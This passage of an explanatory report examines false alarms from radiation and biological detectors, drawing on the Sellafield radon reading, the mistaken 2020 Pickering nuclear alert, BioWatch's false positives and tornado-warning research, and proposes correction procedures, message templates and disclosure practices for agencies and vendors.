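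Later that day the company announced that the radioactivity came from radon, a natural gas that seeps out of rock and soil. Ruling out a leak can take hours because radon leaves radioactive decay products on an air filter, just as a leak could leave radioactive dust. Measuring the filter again later can tell them apart, because most of the activity from ordinary radon disappears within about three hours, while caesium or plutonium would show almost no change.

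In a statement carried by ITV's *Sellafield* (2014), the company named radon as the cause and said the site's operations were not responsible. It also defended the monitors as "extremely sensitive", which was reasonable because the monitor had measured something real. But it gave no figure for the reading and didn't explain how the analysts had ruled out a leak, so a sceptical neighbour had to take the company's word for it. Radon is always present, so its presence alone didn't explain why the alarm sounded that night. The Irish Examiner's *All-clear after Sellafield alert* reported that the company was still trying to find out.

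Officials communicated rather better with Ireland, across the sea from the site. An Irish minister later told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2014) that the UK energy department had informed its Irish counterpart of the reading early in the morning and sent updates throughout the day. The Irish government therefore knew about the reading while its cause was still uncertain, and could follow the investigation.

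### A mistaken alert at Pickering

At 7:23 a.m. on Sunday 12 January 2020, phones, radios and televisions across Ontario carried an alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station, near Toronto, although no incident had occurred. The alert said there had been "NO abnormal release of radioactivity", according to The Conversation.

Emergency Management Ontario's *Public Safety Alerting in Ontario* (2020), a presentation to Canada's nuclear regulator, explains the mistake. At each shift change, a duty officer in the province's emergency operations centre logged in to the live alert system to check that it worked, logged out, and then sent a practice alert on a separate training site. Both sites held the same ready-made nuclear messages. That morning the officer sent one of these messages from the live site, believing that they had switched to the training site.

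The officer recognised the error immediately, yet the province took 108 minutes to withdraw the alert. The inquiry's findings, reported in Global News' *Nuclear false alarm in Pickering was due to human error, investigation finds* (2020), explain much of the delay. The supervisors weren't sure whether or how to send a correction, and most had neither access to the alert system nor training on it. Staff at Pelmorex, the company that runs the national system, repeatedly advised against a second alert because the original had "expired". Pelmorex replied that the province had asked for its recommendation and that the decision was the government's alone.

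The officers also had to write the correction from scratch. Meanwhile, senior officials heard that some equipment at the plant had briefly lost power at 1:21 that morning, which confused them even though it was unrelated to the alert. Fatigue and inexperience may have contributed to the original mistake. The officer who made it had worked seven days in a row. Both officers on duty had been in the job for about six weeks, and a flood emergency had cut their training short.

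The plant's operator announced at 8:06 that the alert was an error, but the province did not send a correction until 9:11. For over an hour, people who had seen only the alert on their phones had no reason to doubt it, and those who had also seen the operator's statement had to decide which official account to believe.

Emergency Management Ontario has since introduced separate logins for the live and training systems, labelled all test messages as tests, and required two people to carry out the check. Staff must now send an "end alert" message immediately after any mistaken alert. Hawaii had already introduced a two-person rule and a command for cancelling alerts after officials took 38 minutes to withdraw a false missile alert in January 2018. Other agencies could make these changes before they issue a false alert.

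### The dispute over BioWatch

BioWatch, a DHS programme that began in 2003, looks for signs of a biological attack in more than 30 US cities. Staff collect air filters, and laboratories test them for the DNA of a few dangerous microbes. If a screening test and a set of verification tests are positive, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and local officials decide whether to warn the public. The programme's long record of false alarms makes it a useful comparison, although it doesn't measure radiation.

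Laboratories declared 149 positive BioWatch results between 2003 and 2014, and none was linked to an attack or a threat to public health, according to GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015). GAO reports that most have been attributed to a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a potentially fatal disease. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were.

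The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) denied that BioWatch's detections of harmless relatives of dangerous microbes were false positives, because the tests had found the DNA they were designed to find. *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2011) counts them as false positives because no attack had taken place. On DHS's account, officials mainly needed an explanation of the readings, but a test that can't tell a dangerous microbe from a harmless relative has made an identification error and needs to be improved.

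In 2011 and 2012, DHS adopted a stricter criterion for a positive result and new tests, including one designed to separate the harmless relatives from the dangerous species. After the last change, there were no actionable results through 2014. GAO cautions that the yearly number had varied widely before, for unknown reasons. A stricter criterion also tends to make a test less sensitive, so, as with the revised portal settings, the fall in alerts does not prove that the system improved overall.

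In 2005, a BioWatch false alarm in Washington led officials to consider closing the National Mall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). City officials learned of the detection only four or five days after the event, and from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rather than DHS. Some health officials later told the committee that they probably wouldn't hand out preventive drugs on a BioWatch result alone and would wait until patients fell ill. Waiting that long would lose most of the early warning BioWatch is meant to provide.

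### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

Those officials resemble the operators with alarm fatigue in the earlier experiments, but the general public might react differently. The best data come from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Researchers call this share the *false-alarm ratio*. It is the fraction of warnings that no tornado follows, which equals one minus the PPV and is not the same as Pfa.

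*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as tornado strength. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher. The study did not measure whether people ignored warnings. Some areas may have storms that are both harder to forecast and harder to escape, which would produce the same pattern.

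In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, asking within a month of each event what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years and found that people in counties with higher ratios were less likely to take protective action. The researchers believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

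By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found, in four online surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, that the actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken action. The table converts the results of both survey studies to the change in the odds of acting when a county's false-alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher.

| Study | What it measured | Change with a higher false-alarm ratio |
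|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries per standard deviation |
| Trainor and colleagues | Any protective action | Odds 18% lower per ten points |
| Trainor and colleagues | Taking shelter | Odds 39% lower per ten points |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Any protective action | Odds 6% higher per ten points (could be chance) |
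| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | Any protective action | Odds 3% higher per ten points (could be chance) |

The second study's published p-values imply 95 per cent intervals from a fall of about 3 per cent to a rise of 15 per cent for one pair of surveys, and from a fall of 6 per cent to a rise of 13 per cent for the other. Both intervals exclude a fall of 18 per cent, so the difference between the studies probably comes from the people, places or methods rather than from a lack of participants in the second. Lim and colleagues studied one region and included many residents of mobile homes, whom the earlier survey had left out. False-alarm ratios in their counties averaged about 87 per cent, so the surveys provide little evidence about what happens when most warnings are correct.

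Both studies found that people underestimate how many warnings are false. In the 2015 study, 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Lim and colleagues' participants estimated on average that 39 per cent of warnings were false, less than half the true figure. This makes the simplest version of the cry-wolf story doubtful, because people are unlikely to lose patience with false alarms they haven't noticed. They may still learn from experience without being able to say how often warnings are false.

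Lim and colleagues cite two other studies whose results also conflict. LeClerc and Joslyn found that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly change compliance with winter weather warnings. Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future tornadoes.

### What carries over to radiological alerts

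The counties in the 2019 study received about 13 tornado warnings in five years, enough for people to gain some experience of them. Most people who live near a nuclear plant will never receive a real alert, so a single false one could be their only experience of the system. None of the tornado studies shows how people react when the only alert they have received was false.

A false tornado warning also usually comes with a real storm. Participants in the 2019 surveys reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Many people care whether there was a good reason for the warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, 35 per cent a warning issued without good cause, and 7 per cent a test or malfunction.

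For radiation, this suggests that a reading that has been explained, as Sellafield's was, should harm later responses less than a mistaken alert such as Pickering's. The driving-simulator study supports this, since drivers trusted alarms with a visible cause more than seemingly random ones. But people can't see radon as they can see a storm, so the agency has to explain what caused the reading. This is still an inference, and a follow-up survey of Ontario residents at their next nuclear alert would test it better.

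Because the evidence is mixed, fear of complacency is a poor reason to withhold a justified alert. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of similar size on casualties, and concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. An agency can correct a false alert quickly without detecting fewer hazards.

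### A procedure for corrections

The three cases suggest a procedure, although nobody has tested it in an experiment.

1. Decide beforehand who may withdraw an alert. Anyone on duty who can send alerts should be able to cancel one sent by mistake, without asking a supervisor or the company that runs the system. Withdrawing a detector's result should require two people, one of them a specialist who has seen the data, because cancelling a true alert could be far worse than leaving a false one in place for another half hour.
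2. Write the correction in advance, in every language the public needs, and store it beside the alert itself. It should go to the same phones and broadcasters as the original, with the same loud tone. A press release or a post on social media will miss many of the people who saw the alert.
3. Set a time limit. Five minutes is reasonable for a mistaken alert, since the sender at Pickering knew at once and needed only a message and permission. Nobody can promise to explain an unusual reading that fast, so the limit there should apply to updates, for example one every 30 minutes until staff find the cause.
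4. Explain the cause the same day, even if the full inquiry takes weeks. Trainor and colleagues note that no official mechanism tells the US public that a tornado warning was false, or why.
5. Publish the record. Ontario released its investigation report and action plan in February 2020, within seven weeks of the alert.

The prepared messages could look like this.

| Situation | Message |
|---|---|
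| Alert sent by mistake | "CANCELLED: We sent the 7:23 a.m. nuclear alert for Pickering by mistake during a test. The plant has not reported an emergency. You do not need to do anything. We will explain what happened by noon at [web address]." |
| Reading not yet explained | "UPDATE: An air monitor at [site] measured [amount] at [time], above its usual level of [amount]. We do not yet know why. [Instruction.] Next update at [time]." |
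| Reading right but harmless | "ENDED: The monitor at [site] worked correctly. It measured radon, a natural gas, and not a leak. We measured the filter again at [time], and the radioactivity had faded as radon's does. You do not need to do anything." |
| Detector wrong | "CORRECTION: On [date] we reported [hazard] at [place]. That was wrong. A laboratory tested the same sample and found [harmless material]. You no longer need to [instruction]. We are changing the test and will report on it by [date]." |

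Ontario limits a phone alert to 600 characters, including both English and French. The message correcting a mistaken alert takes about 215 in English, which leaves enough room for the French. The wording is that the plant "has not reported an emergency", because the duty officer would know this immediately. A firmer statement that all is well can follow once the plant confirms it. Sending that statement separately prevents an unrelated event, like the brief loss of power, from delaying the correction.

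### What agencies and vendors should publish

An accurate error figure can mislead when reported alone. Laboratories had analysed millions of BioWatch samples by 2011, and the system had produced 149 false results by 2014, so fewer than one in 13,000 samples gave a false result. An agency could therefore claim that the system is almost never wrong, even though every alarm it raised was false. Readers need both facts, along with an estimate of how many real hazards the system would catch. With 149 false results and no real ones, the $3/n$ rule from the section on positive predictive value gives 95 per cent confidence that at most about 2 per cent of such alerts are real.

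The published record must also include a definition of what is being counted. The committee wrote in 2011 that actionable results had occurred in "a few dozen instances". That is hard to reconcile with GAO's count of 149 by 2014, because the yearly number was falling after 2010. One possible explanation is that each result comes from a single air collector, so one cloud of harmless bacteria could produce several results.

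The main argument for secrecy is that an attacker could evade a system by knowing which materials it detects poorly or where its sensors are. Publishing even an overall detection rate might encourage an attack if the rate is low, whereas uncertainty about the system may deter one. GAO left deterrence out of its BioWatch analysis because it was hard to discuss meaningfully, so the lack of a figure for this benefit is not a reason to dismiss it.

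The argument for withholding information doesn't justify hiding everything, especially from the people who have to act on the alarm. DHS did not always give health officials the sensitivity, specificity and detection limits of the BioWatch tests, so some laboratory directors responsible for declaring a positive result could not judge the evidence for it. DHS was also initially reluctant to tell local officials where the collectors in their areas were. The committee found serious gaps in trust between the programme and local health staff, and recommended security clearances for essential officials so that they could see restricted information.

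Secrecy can also hide that an agency doesn't know how well its detector works. DHS officials said BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that DHS had not set the performance requirements needed to check this claim against its test results. GAO could report this problem publicly without revealing how to evade the system. An independent auditor with full access can do the same for other detectors.

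| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Number of alerts, their causes, and the times of each alert and correction | Everyone |
| False-alarm probability in ordinary use, with its interval | Everyone |
| Whether an independent tester has checked the system against a written requirement, and the result | Everyone |
| Pd for each material and the smallest detectable amount | Officials who act on alarms, and auditors |
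| Sensor locations | Officials responsible for the area, and auditors |
| Alarm thresholds and other settings | The staff who run and maintain the system, and auditors |

Vendors often have information that no single customer has, because their software may run at dozens of sites. They should report false alarms from all sites, with the software version and the number of items screened, and tell every customer when an error at one site could occur at another. Buyers can require this in the contract. They should also refuse any clause that stops them from publishing their own false-alarm figures, since an agency correcting a public alert will need to explain how often its detector has been wrong before.
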